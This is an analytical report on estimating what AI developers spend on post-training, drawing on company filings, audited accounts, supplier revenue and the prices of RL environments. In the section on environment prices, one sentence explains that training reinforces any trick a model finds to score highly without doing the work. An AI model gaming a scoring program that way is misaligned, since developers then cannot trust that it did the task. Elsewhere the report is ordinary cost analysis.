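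Commercial secrecy is a good reason to withhold recipes, such as the types of environment, scoring rules and settings used for RL, but a much weaker reason to withhold totals. To estimate RL compute, an outsider mainly needs the number of GPU-hours, the type of chip, and whether experiments are included. Competitors would learn from these how heavily a company was investing in RL, but OpenAI and xAI have already strongly hinted at this in their launch announcements. Delaying disclosure would reduce the risk further. DeepSeek published R1's training cost eight months after releasing the model, when the figure had lost much of its commercial value but was still useful to researchers.

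The practical objection, that spending is hard to assign to one model or purpose, is stronger. At a large developer, one experiment may inform several models, and the same chips may train a model one week and serve customers the next. The categories are also disputed, since Dean and Larsen count RL rollouts as internal inference. GPT-6 Astra was trained on data that GPT-5.6 generated, and there is no obvious rule for how much of GPT-5.6's cost to assign to Astra.

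Epoch AI describes how much a compute estimate can depend on the counting rule. When a small model learns from a larger one, compute goes into training the small model, training the larger one, and running the larger one to produce the training material. Policies that set compute thresholds typically count only the first. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute used to train that model. Including the larger model's training in full makes DistilBERT's total more than 30 times as large, and either way of counting is defensible.

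Morrison and colleagues recorded the hours for every stage of a pipeline with at least six development cycles, for two model sizes and two versions of each. They argue that this answers the claim that such accounting is impractical. They want developers to report costs for each stage, including post-training and data generation, or at a minimum the cost of the final runs and a multiplier for development. Both figures are important because a multiplier alone would have the same defect as OpenAI's factor of ten.

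The Olmo 3 example shows that a developer can log chip time by stage. It doesn't show how to divide shared costs, because the developers gave development hours only for the model family as a whole. Two accounts of the final RL run for the larger Think model still differ by a factor of 3.6, and a frontier developer with many more projects would probably have messier records. But a family-level figure with its exclusions stated would still help outsiders a great deal, since the range for Composer 2.5 spans a factor of ten even with a public baseline.

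The companies very likely have rough figures already. A developer near the thresholds in Europe or California has to add up its RL compute to know whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic has proposed that developers publish how they allocate their compute, which is possible only if they can measure it. Epoch AI's article, written with contributors to Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, describes training compute as something companies roughly allocate in advance and others can audit afterwards.

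The same article suggests that governments could regulate companies as a whole to avoid defining every type of compute. Similarly, estimators can use total spending on research computing, such as the totals in company accounts and Anthropic's share filing, to set an upper limit on what post-training could have cost, without dividing that spending between models.

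## Setting a ceiling from company accounts

Even if a company doesn't disclose its post-training costs, its total research and development (R&D) spending sets a ceiling on them, provided it books post-training under R&D, as AI developers normally do. Companies that sell shares to the public have to publish their R&D spending. Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai have done so, and a journalist has published OpenAI's figure. These ceilings are high because R&D includes much besides post-training, but any estimate that exceeds a company's ceiling is wrong.

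### Anthropic's share filing

The largest set of accounts comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with US regulators on 26 October. Anthropic reported $8.95 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026. That is more than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* says Anthropic's computing costs include cloud fees, data-centre facilities and rent, equipment leases, and energy, so adding electricity or buildings to the total would count them twice.

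Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates how much Anthropic spent on compute for research. It starts with total compute spending, then subtracts the cost of revenue (what Anthropic spent on running Claude for paying customers) and the estimated cost of serving free users.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
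| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The $5.93 billion is 66% of the total. It is a floor because Tom's Hardware subtracted $640 million, the most it thought free access could have cost. It doesn't explain how it arrived at that figure. Skipping that subtraction gives a ceiling of $6.57 billion.

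The $6.57 billion figure is slightly too low if the $2.38 billion cost of revenue includes anything other than computing, such as customer support. In that case, customers used less compute than the table suggests, and more was left for everything else. Tom's Hardware gives the serving share as "at most" 27%, which allows for this possibility. The full $8.95 billion is the only strict limit on computing, but $6.57 billion is the sensible figure to work with.

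A finer split isn't possible from outside because Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides that resource between training, research and serving. Answering customers and generating rollouts are technically almost identical jobs. A cloud company's bill shows how many chips Anthropic rented but not what it used them for, so Anthropic has to allocate the cost from its own records. A different allocation rule could move large sums between the cost of revenue and R&D even if the chips did the same work.

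The remainder also includes Anthropic's own use of Claude, which is probably substantial. Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's codebase in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Some of that work supports post-training, such as debugging training environments, but some goes into products and other software.

### Anthropic's R&D beyond computing

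The compute ceiling doesn't cover people or data. Including them requires total R&D expense, which can be worked out from a finance newsletter. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes that Anthropic books model development under R&D rather than cost of revenue, which makes its gross margin look better than it otherwise might. As an illustration, it calculates that moving half of R&D into cost of revenue would lower the first-half gross margin to 55.5%. Cost of revenue would then be 44.5% of $16.29 billion in revenue, or $7.25 billion. Subtracting the actual cost of revenue, $2.38 billion, leaves half of R&D, so the total is about $9.7 billion.

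The other lines of the accounts are consistent with R&D spending of $9.7 billion. Adding the $693 million operating loss to revenue gives total costs of $16.98 billion. Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* reports that $3.17 billion of this went to sales, marketing and partnerships, mostly in fees to cloud companies that resell Claude. Subtracting that and the cost of revenue leaves $11.4 billion for R&D and administration together. R&D of $9.7 billion would leave $1.7 billion for administration, which is plausible.

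If R&D cost $9.7 billion over six months and $5.93–6.57 billion of that was compute, the rest of R&D cost between $3.2 billion and $3.8 billion. That sum covers researchers' pay and any human data and training environments that Anthropic bought for research. It limits spending on the human side of post-training, just as $6.57 billion limits spending on its compute. The limit is rough because some of Claude's internal use may belong to other departments.

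It is less clear where data costs appear. Tom's Hardware describes Anthropic's R&D as mostly compute for training and research, plus internal use, and doesn't mention payments for data. Work that a company commissions to train its next model would normally be an R&D expense. A licence to use a text collection for several years could instead be an asset whose cost the company spreads over those years. An estimator should check the accounting policies in the notes to the financial statements before treating the $3.2–3.8 billion as a limit on data spending.

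### When prices move the ceiling

A ceiling can go out of date quickly, as Anthropic's third-quarter results, added on 2 November, show. Josh You puts compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion for the quarter in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Financial Express reports that the nine-month total rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, from a year earlier. That implies $18.8 billion for the nine months and $9.8 billion for the third quarter, so Anthropic spent more on compute in those three months than in the previous six.

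Much of the increase came from higher prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute came under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. Anthropic gives no figure for the premium. If it was 50%, the $5.0 billion bought as much chip time as $3.3 billion would have under a long contract. Doubling the first-half ceiling would give the wrong spending figure for the second half, and scaling up GPU-hours in line with spending would overestimate them.

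Operating expenses also include charges that bought no computing or labour in the period. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in one quarter, including $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. If Anthropic spreads that charge across departments, much of it falls in R&D and would look like research spending.

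The $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure, is no use as a ceiling because it covers many years and Anthropic records the expense only as the capacity becomes available. The quarterly figures are also unaudited, and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), dated 17 November, still carries the standard warning that the information may change.

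The filing can be used to check an earlier estimate based on press reports. From figures in The Information, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, with $4.1 billion going to R&D and $2.7 billion to inference. The $7.3 billion total is only 7% higher. Epoch AI's estimate of total expenses, $9.7 billion, was less accurate. Daily Sabah reports revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, which imply expenses of about $12.65 billion. Much of the gap is probably because Epoch AI started from a projected loss before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, a measure from which companies often exclude share-based pay as well. Compute figures in press reports can therefore be quite accurate even when the totals reported with them use a different accounting measure.

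### OpenAI's audited accounts

OpenAI's figures became public without a share sale. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives numbers from audited financial documents that the Financial Times independently verified.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion |
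| R&D | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion |
| **Total costs** | **$12.48 billion** | **$34.0 billion** |

The ceiling on post-training in 2025, including people and data, is therefore $19.18 billion. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion of that, or 55%. Zitron believes this payment was most likely for training OpenAI's models. That is a reasonable inference, since Microsoft rents computing to OpenAI on a very large scale, but "training" would also have to include experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

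The $10.59 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft under R&D isn't a ceiling on research computing either, because OpenAI also rents chips from other companies. Those bills would be in the remaining $8.59 billion, along with staff, bought data and anything else OpenAI counts as R&D. OpenAI also paid Microsoft $6.05 billion under the cost of revenue and smaller amounts under other headings, for a total of $17.2 billion. R&D made up 62% of that total, close to the 66% or more that Tom's Hardware found for Anthropic, though the two percentages aren't strictly comparable because OpenAI's covers only Microsoft.

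Part of R&D expense isn't cash, because a company that pays researchers partly in shares normally charges the value of those shares to R&D alongside their salaries. These charges can be very large at a company whose valuation is rising fast, since the same number of new shares counts as a larger expense. They belong in an estimate of what post-training costs the company, including staff, but not in an estimate of the cash it could have spent on compute and training environments. Zitron's figures don't list share-based pay separately, so an estimator can't remove it from the $19.18 billion.

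The audited accounts are consistent with Epoch AI's earlier estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. That would be 64% of the audited R&D expense, leaving $2.8 billion for staff, data and other costs. The estimate could still be off by a billion dollars in either direction.

### Final runs as a share of R&D compute

All these ceilings include the cost of finding out what works, which is usually far higher than the cost of the released model. Denain and Wu's March 2026 study is the best attempt to separate the two using company accounts. MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their R&D compute in the prospectuses for their January listings on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They had also published most of their models, so outsiders could estimate the cost of the final training runs.

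Denain and Wu compared MiniMax's R&D compute from the last quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 with the models MiniMax released in 2025. They compared Z.ai's R&D compute in the year to mid-2025 with the models it released between October 2024 and September 2025. Each release period starts a quarter after the matching compute period to allow for the lag between spending and release.

They took each model's training FLOP from Epoch AI's database, or estimated a range where the developer had disclosed too little. They then converted FLOP into dollars with the usual formula, using a Monte Carlo simulation that drew utilisation and price at random from plausible ranges 50,000 times and recalculated the total each time. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

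| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final runs as a share | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

The OpenAI column comes from Epoch AI's earlier estimate for 2024. The three companies differ greatly in size and business model, but final runs were a minority of spending at all of them. For Olmo 3, development used most of the GPU-hours and final runs used 18%, which is within the same range.

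In this study, a "final run" includes both pre-training and post-training, so the $32 million is a ceiling on what MiniMax spent on the final post-training of its released models. Its total post-training spending could exceed that, because the other 77% of R&D compute includes post-training experiments. For the same reason, 10–20% of a company's R&D compute is not an upper limit on its total post-training spending, and using it as one may leave out most of the cost.

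### How firm the shares are

MiniMax's 22.6% depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video-generation model. MiniMax hasn't disclosed enough to estimate the model's training compute closely, so Denain and Wu give it a median of $18 million and a 90% range of $5–51 million. They defend the median by noting that Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue, and that companies tend to spend more on training their commercially important models. This reasoning is sensible, but the median is still a guess, and it accounts for a large part of the total.

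Without the Hailuo family, the median share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4–23.5%. Denain and Wu acknowledge that this is too low, because they removed Hailuo's final runs from the numerator but couldn't remove its research from the denominator. If Hailuo took the same share of R&D compute as of revenue, the corrected figure would be about 18%. A figure without video is more relevant to language model post-training, so a value between 12% and 18% is a better central estimate for MiniMax than 22.6%.

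Z.ai's 12.3% is more likely to be too high than too low, because its disclosed R&D compute covers only fees to outside computing services. The company also owns and leases some hardware, whose cost the prospectus doesn't give separately. Adding that cost would increase total R&D compute and reduce the share for final runs. The correction is probably small, since Denain and Wu conclude from Z.ai's disclosures that it relies mainly on outside services for its core training and research.

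The price of chip time is a less obvious problem. The prospectuses report what the companies actually paid for R&D compute, but the cost of the final runs is based on an assumed rent of $1.50–3.00 an hour. If a company paid less than the assumed rent, the estimate overstates the share of its budget that went to final runs. MiniMax's stated cost for M1's RL works out at $2.07 an hour, near the middle of the range, so the assumption fits MiniMax. There is no similar check for Z.ai. Each draw in the simulation also applies one price and one utilisation to every model, so errors in these inputs don't average out across models. Using shared values is right if market conditions affect all of a company's runs alike.

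Two Epoch AI pages also disagree about MiniMax's spending on R&D compute. The breakdown of company spending gives $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, while Denain and Wu use $141 million for those nine months plus the last quarter of 2024. The figures can't both be right unless MiniMax spent nothing in that extra quarter or the two figures count different things, and neither page explains the mismatch. If MiniMax spent $30 million in that quarter, its share would drop from 22.6% to between 18% and 19%, before any correction for video.

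Denain and Wu had reason to expect MiniMax and Z.ai to spend a higher share on final runs than OpenAI, because a company behind the frontier can skip some experiments by learning from published research, from rumours, or by training on a leading model's answers. They cite Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. MiniMax's 22.6% fits the idea, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's 9.6%, and most of the gap between MiniMax and Z.ai disappears without Hailuo. Denain and Wu don't think three companies are enough to settle the question, so an estimator should not assume that a frontier developer spends a much smaller share on final runs than a company catching up.

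### Why no account separates post-training

Companies sort costs in their accounts by business function: serving customers, research, selling and administration. Investors use these categories to judge whether the product makes money, which doesn't require knowing whether research chips were used for pre-training or RL. The prospectuses from MiniMax and Z.ai give more detail than usual by separating compute from other R&D, but they don't divide the compute by training stage. Any such division would be partly arbitrary, since an experiment on a new model design may include both pre-training and RL.

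Costs other than computing are even harder to trace. Epoch AI's breakdown of MiniMax's $314 million in expenses for the first nine months of 2025 assigns $142 million to R&D compute, $38 million to inference and $48 million to staff. Epoch AI calculated the residual of $86 million by subtraction. Z.ai's residual was $48 million out of $312 million in the first half of 2025. These residuals may include bought data and training environments, along with advertising, rent and legal fees. The residual can serve as another ceiling, but only on data from outside suppliers, because examples written by a company's own employees would come under staff.

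### Spending and arithmetic

Denain and Wu stress that their figures are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because jobs fail, researchers stop to debug, and chips wait between tests. If final runs took 10% of a company's R&D compute spending and reached 25% utilisation, while everything else averaged 10% utilisation, the final runs would account for 22% of the company's R&D FLOP, more than twice their share of spending.

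For RL, the difference goes the other way, as it did for R1-Zero. A company that spent equal amounts on pre-training at 30% utilisation and RL at 3% would do only 9% of its arithmetic in RL. Reading that 9% as a share of the budget would underestimate RL's cost more than fivefold. A ceiling in dollars has to be divided according to shares of spending, though regulators who set thresholds in FLOP need the share of arithmetic.

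## Estimating spending on contractors, training environments and staff

Anthropic's accounts imply that it spent $3.2–3.8 billion on R&D other than computing in the first half of 2026. Part of that money paid for post-training work by contractors who write and grade answers, firms that build training environments, and Anthropic's own researchers. Suppliers disclose more about these amounts than developers do, because many of them are raising money and want investors to know how fast they are growing, so it is easier to estimate the cost of this work from suppliers' figures.

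### What the suppliers earn

The best recent figures are for Mercor, a start-up that recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other experts to train AI models. Financial documents seen by The Information show gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for 2025. AI model developers accounted for 91% of the first-half revenue. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta was also a customer until a data breach in the spring, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026).

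Surge AI was larger until recently but discloses much less. Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, a profile by a venture firm's research arm, puts its 2024 revenue at $1.2 billion and notes that Surge has published no newer figure. OODA Loop's *Scale AI’s bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion* cites a Reuters report that revenue that year was more than $1 billion, which is consistent with Contrary's figure.

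Scale AI had revenue of $870 million in 2024. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the company, and OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI then ended their contracts with it. Futurum Group's *Mercor’s Acquisition of Deeptune* gives Scale's revenue as $1.13 billion without specifying the period, so the 2024 figure is safer to use.

Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, started selling AI training work in 2025. By April 2026 The Information put its annualised revenue from that business at nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January. Inc. Russia, relaying TechCrunch, reports that micro1 grew from $100 million to $500 million in the eight months to August. Innodata is publicly listed, so its figures are firmer. Its revenue was $90.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times Australia's *Innodata (INOD) Stock Surges 25% on Massive AI Data Wins*,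 and $92.1 million in the second, according to its earnings call (Innodata, 2026).

| Supplier | Latest revenue | Basis | AI developers among its customers |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | 2024 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral; OpenAI until 2025 |
| Scale AI | $870 million | 2024 | Meta; OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI until 2025 |
| Mercor | $614 million | First half of 2026, gross | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab |
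| Handshake | about $1 billion | Annualised, gross, spring 2026 | No names given |
| micro1 | $500 million | Annualised, gross, August 2026 | No names given |
| Turing | about $300 million | Annualised, no date given | OpenAI, from 2022 |
| Innodata | $182 million | First half of 2026 | No names given |

Mercor's monthly revenue reached an annualised $2 billion in June. Using that figure and doubling Innodata's half-year revenue gives a total of a little over $6 billion a year for the seven suppliers. This total is rough because it mixes figures from 2024 and 2026.

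It is still a better guide than most estimates of the market's size. Contrary Research cites one that puts the whole data-labelling market at $2.6 billion in 2026, barely more than Mercor's annualised revenue alone. Contrary Research also calculates a figure of $35–70 billion by taking the capital spending of five large cloud companies, assuming that half is for computing, and assuming that data spending equals 10–20% of that half. Even the low end is more than five times the suppliers' actual revenue. The cloud companies' spending also pays for chips that serve customers and run ordinary business software, neither of which needs training data.

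### From supplier revenue to one developer's bill

Annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a company growing as fast as Mercor, this is far higher than what customers have paid. Mercor's June revenue gives an annualised figure of $2 billion, while doubling its first-half revenue gives $1.2 billion. An estimate of a developer's spending in a given period should use revenue from that period wherever possible.

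Gross revenue is everything customers pay, and net revenue is what the supplier keeps after paying its contractors. Mercor's published growth figures are gross (SiliconANGLE, 2025). About two-thirds of its revenue goes to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a report on Mercor's documents. Handshake pays out a similar share. Its job advertisement (Handshake, 2026) gives a revenue run rate of about $1 billion a year and payments of about $60 million a month to more than 30,000 people, or 72% of revenue. Augment's *Handshake* gives net revenue of about $300 million, which is consistent with that share.

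A supplier's gross revenue is the right starting point for estimating a developer's costs, since the developer pays the supplier's margin as well as the contractors. Starting from Handshake's net revenue would understate its customers' spending by a factor of more than three. Gross and net revenue are easy to confuse. Inc. Russia writes that micro1 keeps 60–70% of its gross revenue, but also gives its net revenue as $150–200 million out of $500 million. On those numbers, micro1 keeps 30–40% and the contractors get 60–70%.

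The next step is to estimate one developer's share of a supplier's revenue, but there is little evidence to go on. Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024, or 12.5% of Surge's revenue that year, and Google's contract with Surge grew to more than $100 million a year. Innodata expects about $51 million in 2026, or 14% of its current annualized revenue, from a large technology company that could become its second-biggest customer. A share of about 10% is therefore reasonable for an important customer, though the largest customer's share could be much higher.

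Shares also differ between suppliers. OpenAI dropped Surge in 2025 but kept buying from Mercor and another supplier, Invisible, so an estimate based on Surge alone would have shown OpenAI's spending falling to zero. The Information reports that OpenAI has a central data team, whereas individual teams and researchers at Anthropic often sign their own contracts. One leaked contract is therefore a poor basis for estimating Anthropic's total spending.

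Developers make some purchases to test models rather than train them. For an article in Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups, frontier developers and newer AI labs. An employee of one start-up said that requests for RL outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one, which would put testing at 5–9% of requests. This is one person's impression and covers only environments. Mercor and its rivals also sell evaluation by experts, so testing could be a larger share of their work overall.

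Finally, an estimator should add the cost of data work the developer organises itself. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently brought substantially more of this work in-house, partly to avoid suppliers' margins and partly to keep their priorities secret. This figure should include only contractors the developer hires directly, since employees come under staff costs.

The table applies these steps to a hypothetical large developer in the first half of 2026. The low case covers only Mercor, Handshake, micro1 and Innodata, the four suppliers with dated figures for 2026. For Handshake and micro1, it assumes steady growth between the published figures, which gives about $420 million and $140 million respectively. The high case adds the other three suppliers at their last known rates, with an allowance for Surge's growth since 2024.

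| Step | Low | High |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suppliers' gross revenue | $1.4 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Paid by AI developers (91%, as at Mercor) | $1.27 billion | $2.73 billion |
| One developer's share (10% or 30%) | $127 million | $819 million |
| For training (80% or 95%) | $102 million | $778 million |
| With contractors hired directly (0% or 25% extra) | $102 million | $973 million |

The estimate is $100–970 million for six months. The developer's share is the largest source of uncertainty, followed by the suppliers' total revenue. Better evidence on either would narrow this range far more than a precise figure for testing.

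Two checks suggest that the biggest buyers are in the upper half of this range. First, Turing's chief executive estimates that AI companies spend 10–20 cents on data for every dollar of computing, which is the ratio Contrary Research used in its calculation. Applying it to the $5.93 billion that Tom's Hardware estimated for Anthropic's training, research and internal use of compute gives $590 million to $1.2 billion. Turing sells data, so its chief executive has a reason to give a high number. Second, OpenAI reportedly planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025, an average of $500 million per half-year, when most of these suppliers were much smaller.

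Developers' payments to suppliers cover more than human work. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. Suppliers also resell data. micro1 sells some datasets to several customers at gross margins of 80–90%, so the price a developer pays may not reflect the hours spent making them.

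### Does human data cost more than compute?

The best-known argument that human data costs more than compute comes from Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They compared the total 2024 revenue of major data suppliers, such as Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, with the total computing cost of training leading models released that year: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. The suppliers' revenue was about 3.1 times the computing cost.

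The two totals don't cover the same things. Suppliers' revenue includes sales of data for experiments, abandoned models and testing, as well as sales to customers that don't develop frontier models. Scale's customers, for example, included General Motors. The computing total covers only the final training runs, as Zhu and Kang state in their footnotes, and leaves out the research before them.

A fairer comparison would include that research. If final runs made up 10–23% of R&D compute, the range Denain and Wu found, the cost of human data falls from 3.1 times the cost of compute to 0.3–0.7 times. OpenAI alone spent an estimated $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, more than twice what Surge and Scale together received from all their customers.

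The argument is stronger if we compare human data only with post-training compute. In the Olmo 3 project, post-training took 21% of all GPU-hours, including experiments. At that share, human data would have cost 1.4–3.3 times as much as post-training compute in 2024. Llama 2 fits this pattern, since its human comparisons were costly and its training runs were cheap.

Long RL runs have probably since made computing a larger post-training expense than human data. If post-training took 21% of Anthropic's $5.93 billion, it cost about $1.25 billion in computing in the first half of 2026. That is more than the high case for human data, and Anthropic's actual post-training share is probably larger than Olmo 3's.

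Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew only 1.3-fold. Total spending on labelling can't have grown 88-fold. Surge and Scale had combined revenue of about $2.1 billion in 2024, and dividing that by 88 gives $24 million for 2023, hardly more than Lambert's estimate for Llama 2 alone. Zhu and Kang note that Mercor drives most of the increase. Mercor's annualised revenue was still only $100 million in March 2025, so it could have a large effect on an average of the suppliers' growth rates, but not on a total of $2 billion. Zhu and Kang don't expect such growth to continue.

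Zhu and Kang assume a price of $100 per example in their two case studies. MiniMax trained M1 on about 140,000 RL samples, which would cost $14 million at that price, or 28 times the roughly $500,000 that MiniMax spent on computing for RL. SkyRL-SQL, a model for database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 examples, which would cost about $60,000. Zhu and Kang point out that data would still cost more than compute if their price were ten times too high.

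But $100 is the cost of having a person write or label each example from scratch, and MiniMax hasn't said it did this. It could have reused public datasets, as Ai2 did. M1's data would have cost less than its compute if the average price was below about $4 a sample. SkyRL-SQL's ratio of 167 is high mainly because a small project needs so little compute.

Zhu and Kang recommend that organisations tracking AI also track spending on human data, which is good advice even if the ratio of 3.1 isn't fair.

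### The price of training environments

Much of the suppliers' growth now comes from RL environments, and Surge markets them as its biggest product. Barber and Denain's interviews are the best public source on environment prices.

| Item | Price |
|---|---:|
| One task | $200–2,000 |
| An especially complex software task (rare) | $20,000 |
| Replica of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
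| A supplier's contract, per quarter | often six or seven figures |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

Several interviewees agreed on the price range for tasks, and two founders independently gave the same premium for exclusivity. The Slack figure comes from one person. The $20,000 figure for a website comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Kourabi and Patel note there that environments for computer use take a lot of routine software engineering.

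Total cost depends more on the number of tasks than on the number of environments. A replica of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often contains only one. Suppose a developer buys 3,000 environments in a year, half of them coding environments with one task each and half of them $20,000 replicas with 200 tasks each. The replicas cost $30 million, and their 300,000 tasks cost another $60–600 million at $200–2,000 each. The 1,500 coding tasks add at most $3 million, for a total of about $90–630 million. Anthropic reportedly has thousands of environments, but we can't estimate their cost closely without knowing the number of tasks.

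Tasks are expensive partly because suppliers test and revise each scoring program many times. They do this because training reinforces any trick the model finds for getting a high score without doing the work. Tasks must also be hard but possible, and several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Tasks become too easy as the model improves, and one interviewee suggested that a developer might discard them at a pass rate of around 70%. Developers therefore have to keep buying or building tasks as they train better models.

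These prices can be compared with the cost of compute per task during RL, which Barber and Denain put at about $2,400, citing Mechanize, a company that builds and sells coding environments. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* forecasts a few thousand dollars per task a year ahead, after a roughly fivefold increase, so its figure for the time of writing was about $500. Mechanize assumed that an attempt at a frontier task used around 100,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged for Grok 4, each attempt costs $1.50, so $500 pays for about 330 attempts.

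Mechanize uses this estimate to argue that developers shouldn't waste compute on cheap tasks, and it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells expensive ones. The estimate values compute at the price charged to customers. That is reasonable if the chips could otherwise have earned that money, but it is well above what a developer pays for them. Anthropic's cost of serving paying customers was about 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If xAI's margin were similar, $2,400 of compute at list price would cost xAI about $350. On that basis, many tasks cost more to buy than to train on once, though a developer can reuse a task in several runs.

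### What developers planned to spend

The largest published figures for environments are for planned spending. In September 2025, Palazzolo reported in The Information (*How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI ‘Co-Workers’*) that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. ForkLog relays a report that OpenAI expected to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030.

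The two figures aren't comparable because OpenAI's includes pay for experts who demonstrate and grade work, while Anthropic's covers only environments. A discussion is weaker evidence than a budget, and neither company has confirmed what it spent. OpenAI's $1 billion would have been about 5% of the $19.18 billion in R&D expense that Zitron reported for 2025, so OpenAI could easily have afforded the plan.

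Anthropic could also have spent $1 billion a year. Half of that, $500 million, would have been 13–16% of its R&D expense other than computing in the first half of 2026. Spending that much with small suppliers seems less plausible, because at $1 million a quarter for each contract, it would take 250 contracts at once. If Anthropic did spend $1 billion, it probably signed much larger contracts with firms like Surge and Mercor, paid heavily for exclusive rights, or built many environments itself.

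No later report gives Anthropic's actual spending on environments, but suppliers' news from 2026 shows that the market has grown. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds environments, and Prime Intellect reported annualised revenue of more than $100 million. Prime Intellect also sells the computing to run environments, as Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) describes, so only part of its revenue is spending on environments, and adding all of it to an estimate of RL compute would count some chips twice.

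Some of this spending also falls outside post-training, because developers use successful attempts from environments as examples for mid-training. Sellers often don't know how their customers use the environments. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard to answer" how customers divide their use between RL and producing examples.

### What job advertisements establish

Job advertisements are most useful for estimating hourly pay. In August 2026 Data Annotation, the Surge subsidiary that recruits its contractors, advertised $25–50 an hour for general work and $75–150 for specialists in engineering, law, medicine and finance. Labelbox has reported what its contractors earn, which is better evidence than advertised rates. According to ForkLog, about 20% earned more than $90 an hour and nearly 10% earned more than $120. Labelbox expected rates for top experts to reach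 $150–250 within 18 months.

The developer pays more than these rates. If the contractor receives two-thirds of what the developer pays, as at Mercor, an hour advertised at $100 costs the developer $150. At Innodata's adjusted gross margin of 49%, the same hour would cost nearly $200 if contractors' pay were Innodata's only direct cost.

Dividing a supplier's payments by an hourly rate also gives an estimate of hours worked. Two-thirds of Mercor's first-half revenue is about $410 million, which would pay for 8.2 million hours at an average of $50 an hour, or 4.5 million at $90. A full-time worker puts in about 1,040 hours in six months, so Mercor's contractors did as much work as 4,400–7,900 full-time employees. This estimate covers work for all of Mercor's customers, and the average rate is a guess.

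The number of people signed up with a supplier is much less informative. Surge has more than a million gig workers, according to Contrary Research. If each worked one hour a week at $25, the lowest advertised rate, Surge would pay them $1.3 billion a year, more than its total revenue in 2024, so most of them must work very little or not at all. Handshake's $60 million a month for 30,000 people averages $2,000 each, equivalent to 40 hours of work at $50 an hour.

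Such claims can be checked against revenue. In February, Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026) relayed a Business Insider report that Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. If those payments were two-thirds of revenue, Mercor's revenue would have been about $820 million a year. That is plausible because it falls between the company's annualised revenue of $450 million in September 2025 and $2 billion in June 2026.

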